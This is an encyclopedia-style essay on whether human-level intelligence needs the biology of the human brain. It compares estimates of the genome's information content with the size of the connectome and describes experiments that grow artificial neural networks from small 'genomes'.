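# Whether human-level intelligence requires the biology of the human brain

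## The question and the argument from a small genome

Researchers in neuroscience, linguistics, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence all ask whether human-level intelligence requires the biology of the human brain. Every undisputed case so far is a living person with a human brain. This may be because nothing else can produce such intelligence, or because evolution happened to reach it this way and other ways exist. One argument for other ways starts from the fact that human DNA carries far too little information to list the connections in a brain. On this argument, intelligence cannot depend on the exact construction of any one brain, and a different kind of physical system, such as a computer, could have it too.

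### The basic terms

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Neurons influence one another mainly at synapses, small junctions whose strength can change with experience. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. The full map of these connections is the connectome. Neuroscientists also speak of a brain's "wiring", which in *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) means both which neurons connect and how strongly.

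The genome is the complete DNA sequence of an organism, about 3.1 billion base pairs in one set of human chromosomes. A genome and a connectome can be compared by measuring both in bits. A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing gave the example of a wheel that clicks through three positions, which stores about 1.6 bits; an early computer at Manchester stored about 165,000. A base pair has four possible values, so it holds log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A list of connections also has a length in bits, so one can ask whether it would fit in the genome.

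### Intelligence and consciousness

Human-level intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out the range of intellectual tasks that people can, about as well as they do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly defines human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Some researchers doubt that "intelligence" names a single property that can be measured across people and machines. Chalmers replies that most of his argument can be made without the word, by comparing systems on specific capacities, such as programming ability or a particular kind of reasoning.

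Consciousness, unlike intelligence, concerns whether a system has experiences at all. Chalmers separates the two by defining intelligence wholly in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He does this to set aside the objection that a machine might do everything a person does and still lack consciousness or understanding. On his definition, a machine that did everything a person does would be intelligent, and whether it was conscious would remain an open question.

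Turing had made a similar choice sixty years earlier. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with players in another room, one of them a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that voice and appearance play no part. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. With this approach, even an impressive result about behaviour does not help settle whether a machine has experiences.

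### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from a small genome runs as follows.

1. The human genome holds too little information to list the brain's connections.
2. The genome therefore specifies rules by which a brain grows and learns.
3. Those rules produce intelligence in brains whose wiring differs from one person to the next.
4. So human-level intelligence does not require any exact wiring.
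5. Rules of that size could run in another medium, such as a computer.
6. So human-level intelligence is possible on other substrates, a substrate being the physical material in which a process runs.

Parts of this argument go back to Turing, who proposed that programmers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educate it. He presumed that the child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program.

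*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives a modern version of the argument's opening steps. It argues that the genome cannot contain a detailed description of the brain's connections. The genome must instead specify a broad architecture and some basic principles, and those are evidently enough for a healthy child in a reasonable environment to grow up intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in a December 2025 interview with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. He suggested that evolution may have stored reward functions in the genome, the signals that mark outcomes as good or bad for a learner. A reward function can take up a single line of code, and a thousand such lines need very little space.

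None of this establishes step 6. The textbook's author uses the genome to argue that the principles of thought are few enough for people to grasp, but treats the possibility of an intelligent computer as beyond serious doubt. Zador accepts steps 1 and 2 but argues that a machine will match human abilities only if its designers build it on the same principles as a brain, so the later steps need separate support.

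The earlier steps also have a gap, because a short set of rules can have exactly one outcome. Zador's simplest example is a nervous system in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. That single rule fixes the wiring for any number of neurons. A contributor to the forum thread *evolution could encode the brain in dna* gives an example from computer science, a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts and does the same thing every time. So the genome could be tiny and still fix every synapse, in the way that a short program fixes a long output. The genome's small size rules out an explicit list of connections, but it does not show that the wiring is free to vary.

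The observation in step 3 that brains actually vary does show this. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that genetically identical organisms come out different even when researchers raise them in effectively identical environments. They therefore reject the popular comparisons of the genome to a blueprint or a computer program, since both suggest that all the details exist in advance. They think a recipe is a closer comparison, because nobody can bake the same cake twice. They propose that the genome resembles a generative model, the kind of artificial network that stores a compressed description of, say, horses and can produce new horse pictures that differ in detail but are all recognisably horses. If intelligence survives this variation, no single wiring diagram can be necessary for it.

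Much of the information that the genome lacks comes from the world. In the forum thread's example, evolution "hardcodes" the concept of a bear by relying on parents to show their children pictures of bears. Every child would end up with the concept although the DNA held no description of the animal. This is usually called learning, but it also lets evolution store information using very little DNA. A mind built from a short list of rules would therefore need an upbringing too. Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

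### From other wiring to another medium

The argument as it stands is weakest at step 5. Steps 1 to 4 compare human brains only with each other, and all human brains consist of living neurons, grew from a fertilised egg, and run on the same chemistry. Showing that intelligence tolerates differences in wiring therefore doesn't directly show whether it tolerates a change of material.

The phrase "rules of that size" can also mislead, because the rules that build a brain are the genome together with the cell and the physics that acts on both. A human genome is easy to copy onto a computer, but the copy is only a text file. Mitchell and Cheney explain that a DNA sequence directly encodes affinity: how readily particular stretches of DNA and RNA, and the proteins made from them, bind to other molecules. These affinities have an effect only inside a cell. A recipe need not describe the chemistry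 of baking, because the oven and the ingredients supply it. Similarly, the genome need not specify most of the building process, because cells organise themselves. A computer would have to simulate the cell and the physics as well as the genome, or else run other rules with the same useful result.

Turing observed that the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer made of wheels and cards, with no electricity. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is only a superficial likeness. This is an example of substrate independence, the thesis that a process can run in different materials as long as its organisation is preserved. The thesis holds for digital computation, but whether it holds for thought depends on whether a computation can reproduce the brain's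 contribution to intelligence.

Chalmers argues that it is. His first premise is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws. His second is that people will in time be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. His third is that such an emulation would count as human-level AI. An opponent has to deny one of these premises, and Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not wholly mechanical. He finds little evidence for that view but does not regard the matter as settled. His argument does not use the size of the genome. If it succeeds, it establishes step 5, and the earlier steps matter mostly for judging how hard the task would be.

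### What "requires human biology" can mean

People who disagree about whether intelligence requires human biology are often disagreeing about different claims.

The strictest claim is that intelligence requires the exact wiring of a human brain, or something very near it. Few people defend this outright, but it underlies the intuition that creating a mind would require copying a brain synapse by synapse. Relevant evidence includes calculations of how much information the genome can hold and comparisons between the brains of genetically identical animals. The most direct evidence comes from people who think and speak with unusual brains, since one well-documented case of ordinary intelligence with substantially different wiring would refute the claim.

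A more serious candidate is the brain's innate organisation, meaning the cell types, layout of regions, ways of learning and built-in drives that healthy human brains share because of how they develop. Two people can have all of this in common and still differ at countless synapses. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes one proposal of this kind by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, whose contents come from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held that intelligence arises from a large society of simple and very different processes, with no single principle behind them, and he cited the hundreds of distinct regions that anatomists find in the brain.

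The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that part of the mind is innately specialised, and that people have an inborn capacity, Universal Grammar, which makes human languages learnable and limits the forms they can take. In his Principles and Parameters model, a child uses pieces of linguistic experience to arrive at a specific grammar. *Generative Mechanisms* (Ellerman, 2021) uses this model as an example of a code at work. Chomsky's view is a claim about how the mind is organised, and it would leave open whether engineers could build the same organisation into a machine.

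Zador's conclusion also leaves that open. He grants that an aeroplane flies faster and higher than a bird and carries more cargo, but says that no aeroplane can dive into the water to catch a fish. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human capacities, and that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match them. He is writing to encourage engineers to copy that structure. The main evidence for or against such claims is how much children know that their experience could not have taught them, and whether artificial networks without the supposed inborn structure can learn the same things. Unusual human brains are weaker evidence, because a person whose brain developed abnormally still has a human genome and may have kept most of the innate organisation.

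The remaining claim is that intelligence requires living material. On this view, a silicon machine could not be intelligent even with the right organisation, because it lacks the chemistry of neurons or because it is not alive. Studies that compare living brains cannot test this, because those brains are all made of the same material. The claim has to be judged by philosophical arguments, above all the dispute over functionalism (roughly, the view that what matters for a mental state is what it does), and by the performance of systems that are not alive.

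### Possible, feasible, built

Step 6 concludes only that human-level intelligence on another substrate is possible in principle. Turing likewise asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. If a laboratory failed to build such a computer, that would not show that it is impossible.

Feasibility is harder to establish. Chalmers argues from evolution that because a process with no foresight produced human-level intelligence, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history, or a great deal of luck, that nobody could reproduce. He was less hesitant about whether human-level AI was possible than about when it would arrive. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one-half, and said he would be surprised to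 see it within three decades.

The small genome supports feasibility less than it first appears to. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger agrees that the information needed to grow a brain is very small compared with a description of the finished brain. But nobody can predict the finished brain from that information without growing it. He doubts that engineers will get close to human-like intelligence unless they build in a growth process and evolutionary selection. If he is right, a compact set of rules exists, but finding it could still require running something like evolution and waiting for the results.

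Whether anyone has already built such a system depends on how particular machines perform across the range of human tasks. A success would show that such a system is both possible and feasible. If the machine contained no living material, it would also refute the claim that such material is necessary. It would refute Zador's thesis about innate organisation if its design owed little to the brain, but not if it closely copied the brain's architecture.

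## How much of the brain the genome can specify

The argument from a small genome starts by comparing how much information human DNA can hold with how much a list of the brain's connections would contain. In all the published comparisons, the list is much too long to fit in the genome. Some put it at under a million times the genome's size, and one puts it at half a billion times.

### The size of the genome

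One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At 2 bits each, they can hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes (MB). Nearly every cell has two sets, one from each parent. The science writer Dynomight counts both in *How Much Information is in DNA?* and gets about 1.5 gigabytes (GB). Most versions of the calculation count only one set, because the two are almost identical and the second adds little information.

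The 775 MB is a storage capacity, and much of the DNA that fills it may do nothing for the body. One way geneticists look for the useful part is to line up the human genome with those of other species and pick out stretches that have changed more slowly than they would have if mutations there made no difference. Natural selection has presumably been removing mutations from these stretches, which are called constrained. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* gives one estimate, equivalent to about 64 MB of the 775 MB. About 70 million of these constrained base pairs, more than a quarter, lay outside any gene or regulatory site that the analysis had on record. An earlier study, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, compared humans with 33 other mammals and found about 215 million constrained base pairs, which is 7% of the genome, or 54 MB.

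A much larger figure comes from the ENCODE project, which catalogues working parts of the genome by looking for chemical activity. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, ENCODE's researchers claimed they could assign a "biochemical function" to 80% of human DNA, which would be 620 MB. Critics soon objected that this relied on an extremely loose definition of function. In a later ENCODE paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, a stretch of DNA counts as functional if it specifies a molecular product or has a biochemical activity with a role in regulating genes. DNA could meet that standard without affecting whether the organism survives. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combines 22 kinds of evidence, including conservation and chemical signals, and classes 33.3% of the genome as functional.

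The 64 MB figure is the most relevant to the brain. Mutations gradually scramble DNA that selection does not protect, so the instructions human brains depend on should mostly show up as constrained. The figure may be somewhat low, because comparing species can miss DNA that became useful only recently. But using 80% instead of 8.2% would raise it only about tenfold, and the gap between the genome and the connectome is far larger than that.

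### The size of the connectome

A list of connections has to record which neuron each synapse leads to and how strong the synapse is. Suppose that 4 bits are enough for the strength, which allows 16 levels, and that another 4 bits are enough to identify the target neuron. Using 4 bits for the target is reasonable even in a brain with 100 billion neurons if neurons connect mostly to cells nearby. If a neuron forms synapses with 1,000 of the 10,000 cells within its reach, recording which ones takes about 4,700 bits, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

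A list of 100 trillion synapses at 8 bits (one byte) each would take up 100 terabytes (TB), about 130,000 times the size of the whole genome and 1.6 million times the size of its constrained part. The list would fit in the genome's 775 MB only if each synapse took up less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Zador makes the opposite assumption about distance and lets any neuron connect to any other. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He leaves out connection strengths because synapses are noisy and the brain may not need to set their strengths very precisely. His count includes the order in which each neuron's thousand partners are listed, which carries no information. Leaving out the order reduces the figure to about 28 bits per synapse, a difference that hardly matters at this scale.

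By the same calculation, a genome could specify every connection in a very small nervous system. Zador's example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one of 302 neurons takes just over 8 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 7 kilobytes. The worm's genome has room for that, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

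A list of synapses may also leave out important information. Hiesinger told Brain Inspired that some of a brain's information lies in its molecules, such as the neuromodulators that diffuse through whole areas and change how strongly neurons affect each other. Adding such details would make the list longer, which would worsen its mismatch with the genome.

### Why published ratios differ

Zador writes that the genome's capacity is "at least six orders of magnitude too small", a factor of at least a million. His own figures give a factor of about 460,000, which is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ divided by the 8 billion bits (1 GB) he allows the genome. The slip does not affect his conclusion, and counting only the constrained DNA would raise the factor to about 7 million.

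Michael Nielsen, who wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, takes the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees to be about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits, and assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain. The resulting 125 million bits equal about 25 million words of English, or roughly 30 King James Bibles. He allows ten decimal numbers, about 700 bits, for each connection in the connectome, which makes 7 × 10¹⁶ bits in all, or about half a billion times the genetic figure. His ratio differs from that of the one-byte calculation only because he counts a fiftieth as much DNA and nearly ninety times as much information per synapse.

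However, Nielsen's ratio compares unlike things. The 125 million bits describe only how a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's, while the 7 × 10¹⁶ bits describe a whole human brain, including what it shares with a chimpanzee's. Nielsen guesses that the key to intelligence does not lie mostly in the shared part, but he concedes that it may. If it does, the 125 million bits leave out most of what the genome contributes to intelligence.

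The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has published several comparisons of the information in the genome with the complexity of the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he reduces an 800 MB genome to 23 MB of "useful information" by removing redundancy, such as a sequence called ALU that recurs hundreds of thousands of times. He estimates that the brain's connection data are a million times greater than the information in the genome. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as saying that the compressed genome has about 50 MB and that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. Together, these figures imply that the second version puts the brain's apparent complexity about 200 times higher than the first.

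Removing redundancy cannot shrink the genome as far as Kurzweil says. Dynomight reports that repeated sequences make up 50 to 60% of human DNA, so deleting all of them would still leave over 300 MB. The best general compression reduces the genome's size by only about 25%. Some programs shrink a person's genome by more than 99%, but they store only its differences from a standard human genome, which the recipient must already have. Kurzweil's estimates of 23 and 50 MB are fairly close to the 64 MB of constrained DNA, but he is wrong to attribute them to redundancy.

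| Source | Genome information | Connection list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per synapse, whole genome | 775 MB | 100 TB | 130,000 |
| One byte per synapse, constrained DNA | 64 MB | 100 TB | 1.6 million |
| Zador | 1 GB | 460 TB | 460,000 |
| Kurzweil in Edge | 23 MB | – | 1 million |
| Kurzweil in Scientific American | 50 MB | – | 100 million |
| Nielsen in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* | 16 MB | 8,750 TB | half a billion |

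### What the genome could hold instead

Rules can take up much less space than a list because one rule can apply many times. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, may consist of many copies of one basic circuit, and Zador notes that its visual and auditory parts have quite similar wiring. Marblestone made the same point to Patel by comparing artificial networks, where the code for eight layers is hardly longer than the code for three. On this view, a few genetic changes could have been enough to enlarge the human cortex.

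Rules of growth can also produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador cites experiments in which young raised by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. The tendency to dig a certain kind of burrow must therefore be inherited through DNA, even though the DNA cannot list the connections of a mouse's brain.

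The genome could also specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Byrnes assigns these to a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the cerebellum, needs only a general layout and a rule for changing synapses. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, needs many separate instructions because it contains its species' particular reflexes and rewards.

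Marblestone explained to Patel how a learned idea can come to trigger a crude inborn reaction. A person may flinch by instinct when something small and dark darts towards the skin. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever information the cortex has. As the person learns about spiders, these neurons come to respond to the word "spider", or to a remark that one is on the person's back. The genome then needs to specify only the flinch and the predictor, because the person learns the concept of a spider from experience. Marblestone reports in Asterisk that Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors and expects there to be hundreds to thousands of them.

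A thousand reward signals would fit easily in the constrained genome. If each took a kilobyte of DNA, together they would take about 1 MB, less than 2% of the space. In a similar argument, Patel gave the size of the whole genome as 3 gigabytes, which counts each base pair as a byte. A base pair is only a quarter of a byte, so the genome holds about 750 MB, even less than he thought.

Surveys of cell types provide some evidence for this division. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He thinks inborn circuits need many cell types because two neurons can connect without learning only if they carry distinctive proteins that mark them as partners. The cortex has fewer types, which fits the idea that it contains repeated copies of a general-purpose learning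 circuit. This evidence is indirect, since a count of cell types does not show what the cells do. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as far from validated in its details.

Byrnes has another reason, independent of genome size, to think that the learning rule is fairly simple. People can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed while their brains were evolving. A learning method that works so far outside its original setting can rely only on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of parts. The brain could still have more specialised inborn mechanisms alongside this method.

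The size of the genome does not rule out inborn expectations about objects, faces or grammar. At Nielsen's conversion rate of one bit per letter, 64 MB equals about 100 million words of English. A genome of that size is far too small to list every synapse but has plenty of room for such expectations. Its size therefore cannot settle whether the human mind is mostly a general learner or, as Chomsky holds, partly specialised from the start.

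### Whether a small genome means a simple brain

Kurzweil also infers from the small genome that people can understand the brain's design. He assigns half of his 50 MB to the brain and translates the resulting 25 MB into a million lines of computer code. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers calls the premise "utterly false". According to Myers, the genome contains molecular tools and a regulatory logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain develops through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

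Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from DNA, and that the size of the genome was only one of his several arguments that the brain's design is less complex than some people suppose. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that nobody can put a limit on the complexity of a process by measuring the seed that starts it. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word need very little information.

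An exact definition of "complexity" helps in judging this exchange. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, also called its description length, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of 12 billion zeros has a very short description, because a short program can print zero 12 billion times. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

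The length of a description depends on what the receiver already has. Dynomight illustrates this with someone who sends friends one of three photographs of pet rabbits, each a 1 MB file. If the friends already have all three photographs, one or two bits are enough to indicate which one to look at. Anyone who saw only those bits would badly underestimate how much information the picture contains.

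The mathematics puts a limit on this dependence. For any two general-purpose computers, the description lengths of an object x satisfy

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes the first computer imitate the second. The constant is the same for every x, so it hardly matters for very large objects. But nothing guarantees that c is small next to 64 MB, and a living cell is a very different decoder from a laptop.

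Applied to a brain, the same reasoning gives another inequality. If development turns a genome into a brain with the help of a decoder, a stream of experience and some random events, then

K(brain) ≤ genome + decoder + experience + chance + a small constant

where each term stands for the length of its own description. The inequality holds because one program could contain all four descriptions and run the development. Kurzweil's conclusion would follow for an adult brain only if the last three descriptions were short. Myers is right that they need not be. His own comparison shows where the extra information comes from, though, because operating systems and games do not emerge from a processor. Programmers write them and add them from outside. In a brain, most of what corresponds to software comes from experience, so the size of the genome can still limit the inherited design, as long as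 the decoder holds no large hidden part of it.

### The cell and the womb

Proponents of developmental systems theory, a tradition in biology, stress the importance of the decoder. As Mitchell and Cheney describe the theory, DNA is one of several inherited resources, along with the cell, its environment and, in some species, culture, and none of them has a privileged role. A fertilised egg contains a particular set of proteins as well as DNA, and the DNA is packaged in chromatin, which leaves some stretches open for use and closes off others. So the first cell already contains information about which parts of the genome will be active.

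The main reply is that this information also comes from DNA. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the parents' genomes directed both the egg's proteins and its chromatin. Byrnes makes the same reply about the machinery of the cell and the womb, and thinks the remaining chemical marks on DNA contain much less design information than the sequence itself. This reply covers anything a genome rebuilds in every generation, but not structures that pass directly from one cell to the next without the DNA specifying them. How much these structures contribute is uncertain.

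The extra information could support the idea of a detailed brain plan only if it were about brains, but much of the cell's machinery is far more general. Marblestone observes that people share many genes with yeast, because much of any genome goes towards having a cell that can obtain energy, recycle waste and copy itself. Yeast has no brain, so what human cells share with it can hardly contain a plan for one.

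The decoder matters more in asking whether a computer could do the same job, because a simulation would also have to include the physics and chemistry that the genome doesn't need to specify. Mitchell and Cheney's examples include protein folding, the pull of membranes and the forces that make cells stick together. The basic laws of physics are short to write down, so the total description could still be quite small, but running the simulation would take a lot of computation.

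Dynomight proposes measuring how much a person's DNA could be shortened and still produce, from the same kind of cell, someone with the same appearance and abilities. Dynomight guesses that between 2 and 25% of the 12 billion bits in both sets of chromosomes would have to remain, and converts this to 60 to 750 MB. That calculation multiplies by 2 bits per base pair twice, so the correct range is 30 to 375 MB. The 64 MB of constrained DNA falls within the corrected range, but the range is still only a guess.

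### Chance and experience

Random events can greatly lengthen the description of a brain without adding anything useful. Mitchell and Cheney describe gene activity as inherently noisy, and use an image that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A developing cell is like a ball rolling down a landscape towards one of several valleys, each representing a type of cell. The genes shape the landscape, but where the valleys begin, a small disturbance can send the ball either way.

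A full connectome would record the results of countless such accidents. Some unknown share of the 100 terabytes is therefore noise, and another brain could have different noise and work just as well. Kurzweil says in Edge that the brain's wiring follows a plan with a lot of randomness in it, which experience then organises. The ratio of 130,000 therefore does not mean that a brain contains 130,000 times as much useful information as the genome. Myers says that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake, that the differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them. If he is right, a working brain needs variety among its neurons, but evolution cannot have fixed the particular differences.

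Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to a generative model, an artificial network with a narrow middle layer. That layer is too small to store the training pictures, so training leaves it encoding only what they have in common. The genome likewise has to specify what working human brains share and can leave out the details of each one. This strengthens the claim that intelligence does not depend on exact wiring.

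It also undermines assigning half the genome to the brain. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic variants affect several traits, so nobody can isolate the brain's share and measure it. Mitchell and Cheney do think evolution can adjust traits separately, as breeders can change one feature of an animal without changing others. But this separateness comes from many genes acting in combination, which a million lines of readable code represents poorly.

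The genome can be shorter still because experience supplies some of the information, as when parents show their children pictures of bears. The relevant quantity is conditional description length, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. A program that prints a novel from nothing has to contain the whole novel in some form, but a program with access to a library that owns the book needs only a shelf number.

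A genome could in principle also give instructions about circuits that form only through learning. It might direct development to copy a trained circuit from one region to another, or to combine parts of two circuits into a third. The result could be very elaborate and still need only a short instruction, because learning would supply most of the detail. This is a logical possibility, not an observation about real brains, but it means that a short genome does not prove that the mature brain has a simple design. The method works only for structure that the environment reliably provides, so it would not help to encode an arbitrary pattern found nowhere in the world.

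### Short programs can be hard to find and slow to run

Even if a few dozen megabytes of rules are enough to build an intelligent brain, engineers would still have to find them. There are about 2^510,000,000 different strings as long as the constrained genome, and a feature that depends on exactly 100 bits being right turns up by chance about once in 10³⁰ tries. Growth does not make this search easier, because a random genome would also set off complicated chemistry but would almost certainly produce nothing useful.

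Many different genomes can produce a working brain, since everyone's genome is somewhat different and most people's brains work. Evolution also kept partial successes and built on them, which is far more efficient than guessing. Even so, Zador says its search ran for hundreds of millions of years over countless quadrillions of individuals. He thinks an artificial search may be much faster. Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code does not show how long that search would take, because knowing a program's length helps very little in writing it.

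A program's description length does not measure how long the program takes to run. This is the main issue for Hiesinger, who says that the information in DNA unfolds only through growth. He compares the genome to a book that nobody can open directly at page 255. A cell may need some thirty different proteins at the same moment to read a particular passage, and that combination would almost never occur by accident. Earlier stages of growth have to bring the proteins together, and the passage then helps to set up the next stage.

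Hiesinger and his colleagues have tried the artificial equivalent by letting a genome grow a network, selecting the networks that performed well and repeating the process. Hiesinger told Brain Inspired in 2022 that for a single task this took far more time and energy than ordinary training, which already required a lot of both.

The resources that Hiesinger's method requires are a good reason to think it would be slow, but they do not show that no faster method exists. Predicting the exact brain that a given genome will produce may well require following its growth step by step, but an engineer who wants to build some kind of intelligent system does not need that prediction. Hiesinger accepts that trained networks already outperform people at many individual tasks, although in 2022 he also pointed to their tendency to forget an old skill while learning a new one. *Encoding innate ability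 through a genomic bottleneck* explores a possible middle course, using a small artificial genome to set a network's starting connections.

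## Experiments that grow artificial networks from small genomes

A genome of a few dozen megabytes is too small to list every connection in a brain, but it can hold rules for forming them. Several groups have used artificial neural networks to test whether such short rules can produce a network that is useful before it has learned anything. In these networks, researchers can count every connection and every number in the "genome".

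An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces those errors.

### One network that wires another

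In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, published in September 2024, Zador and his colleagues Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov used two kinds of network. A large p-network (for "phenotype") performs the task, and much smaller g-networks (for "genome"), one for each layer, hold the rules for wiring it. For recognising handwritten digits, the method works like this:

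1. Every neuron in the p-network has a label of ten binary digits. For an input neuron, which reads one pixel of the picture, the label gives the pixel's position. The 800 neurons in the middle layer just have numbers.
2. The p-network starts with random weights and trains on 10,000 pictures.
3. A g-network reads the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, its estimate of the strength of their connection. It trains until its outputs come close to the p-network's actual weights.
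4. The g-networks then generate a complete new set of weights, from which the p-network starts its next round of training.
5. The cycle repeats 500 times.

The labels loosely imitate biology. Each binary digit represents whether a particular molecule is present on the neuron, and the molecules on two neurons determine how strongly those neurons connect.

The g-networks are too small to memorise the weights. The p-network for digits has 636,010 adjustable numbers, and one set of g-networks has only 1,973, which is 322-fold compression. The g-networks therefore have to capture regularities in the wiring. Formally, the aim is to minimise

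J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀(G) is the p-network's error rate before any training of its own, H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts against it. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size of the g-networks and minimised the error.

### Performance before training

They tested newly generated p-networks on pictures not used in training. Besides the digits, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on either task.

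| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether the g-networks helped only by getting the general range of weights right. They shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, which kept the same values but put them in the wrong places. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the g-networks must have encoded where the strong and weak connections belong. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, which suggests that a suitable range of weights is useful in itself.

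The compression figures leave out the networks' architecture, which also helps them work. The g-networks set the weights, but the researchers chose the architecture. For CIFAR-10, they used a convolutional network, which looks for the same visual patterns everywhere in a picture. This design is part of the decoder, much as the cell is for a real genome, so the 14,958 numbers in the largest CIFAR-10 genome don't include it.

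The method also worked for video games. In BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, an untrained p-network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well as a fully trained one, even when its genome held fewer than a thousand numbers (about 3,500-fold compression). However, training only about doubles the score of a random network in this game, so there was less skill to encode than the compression ratio suggests.

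HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that has to run forward, allowed much less compression. At 4.9-fold compression, the generated network ran nearly as well from the start as it ever did. The p-network for HalfCheetah has only 6,092 weights, so there was little to compress.

Compression also changed how the animal ran. When its network had been trained from random weights, the animal often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With the generated networks, it ran normally. When the researchers raised the simulated gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the generated ones recovered much sooner because the odd gaits did not suit the new conditions. A small genome seems to have favoured simple solutions that were easier to adapt.

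### Whether a small genome helps later learning

Shuvaev and colleagues argue that evolution should favour ability at birth. In their simple mathematical model, mistakes lower an animal's chance of surviving, and within several dozen generations animals born skilled replace those that must learn everything. They admit that this does not explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. Since human infants are among the most helpless, how a genome supports later learning matters at least as much for human intelligence as the abilities it provides at birth.

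The networks generated from genomes started at a higher level of performance than ordinary networks, but then improved no faster than ordinary networks that had already reached that level.

The digit genome also didn't help with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Networks that started from it learned slightly more slowly than networks with random weights, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that recognizing digits is too simple a task to require general knowledge about images.

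The CIFAR-10 genome did better on photographs of house numbers. A network starting with random weights needed about 20 passes through the training pictures to learn the task. Copying all the weights from a trained CIFAR-10 network reduced this to one pass, and generating the weights from a genome 92 times smaller than the full set worked just as well.

The advantage came from the early layers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with copied ones. When they transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than it did from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the old categories. The genome could therefore store something general about images, but only when the original task required it.

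### Rules written as genes

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, use a more biological encoding. They calculate all the weights in a layer at once:

W = X O Xᵀ

Table X lists how active each gene is in each neuron, and Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. Input and output neurons can have separate X tables. Table O lists, for every pair of genes, how strongly a neuron with one tends to connect to a neuron with the other. Unlike Shuvaev and colleagues, they never train the weights directly. After each batch of pictures, they discard the weights, adjust X and O by gradient descent, and generate new weights.

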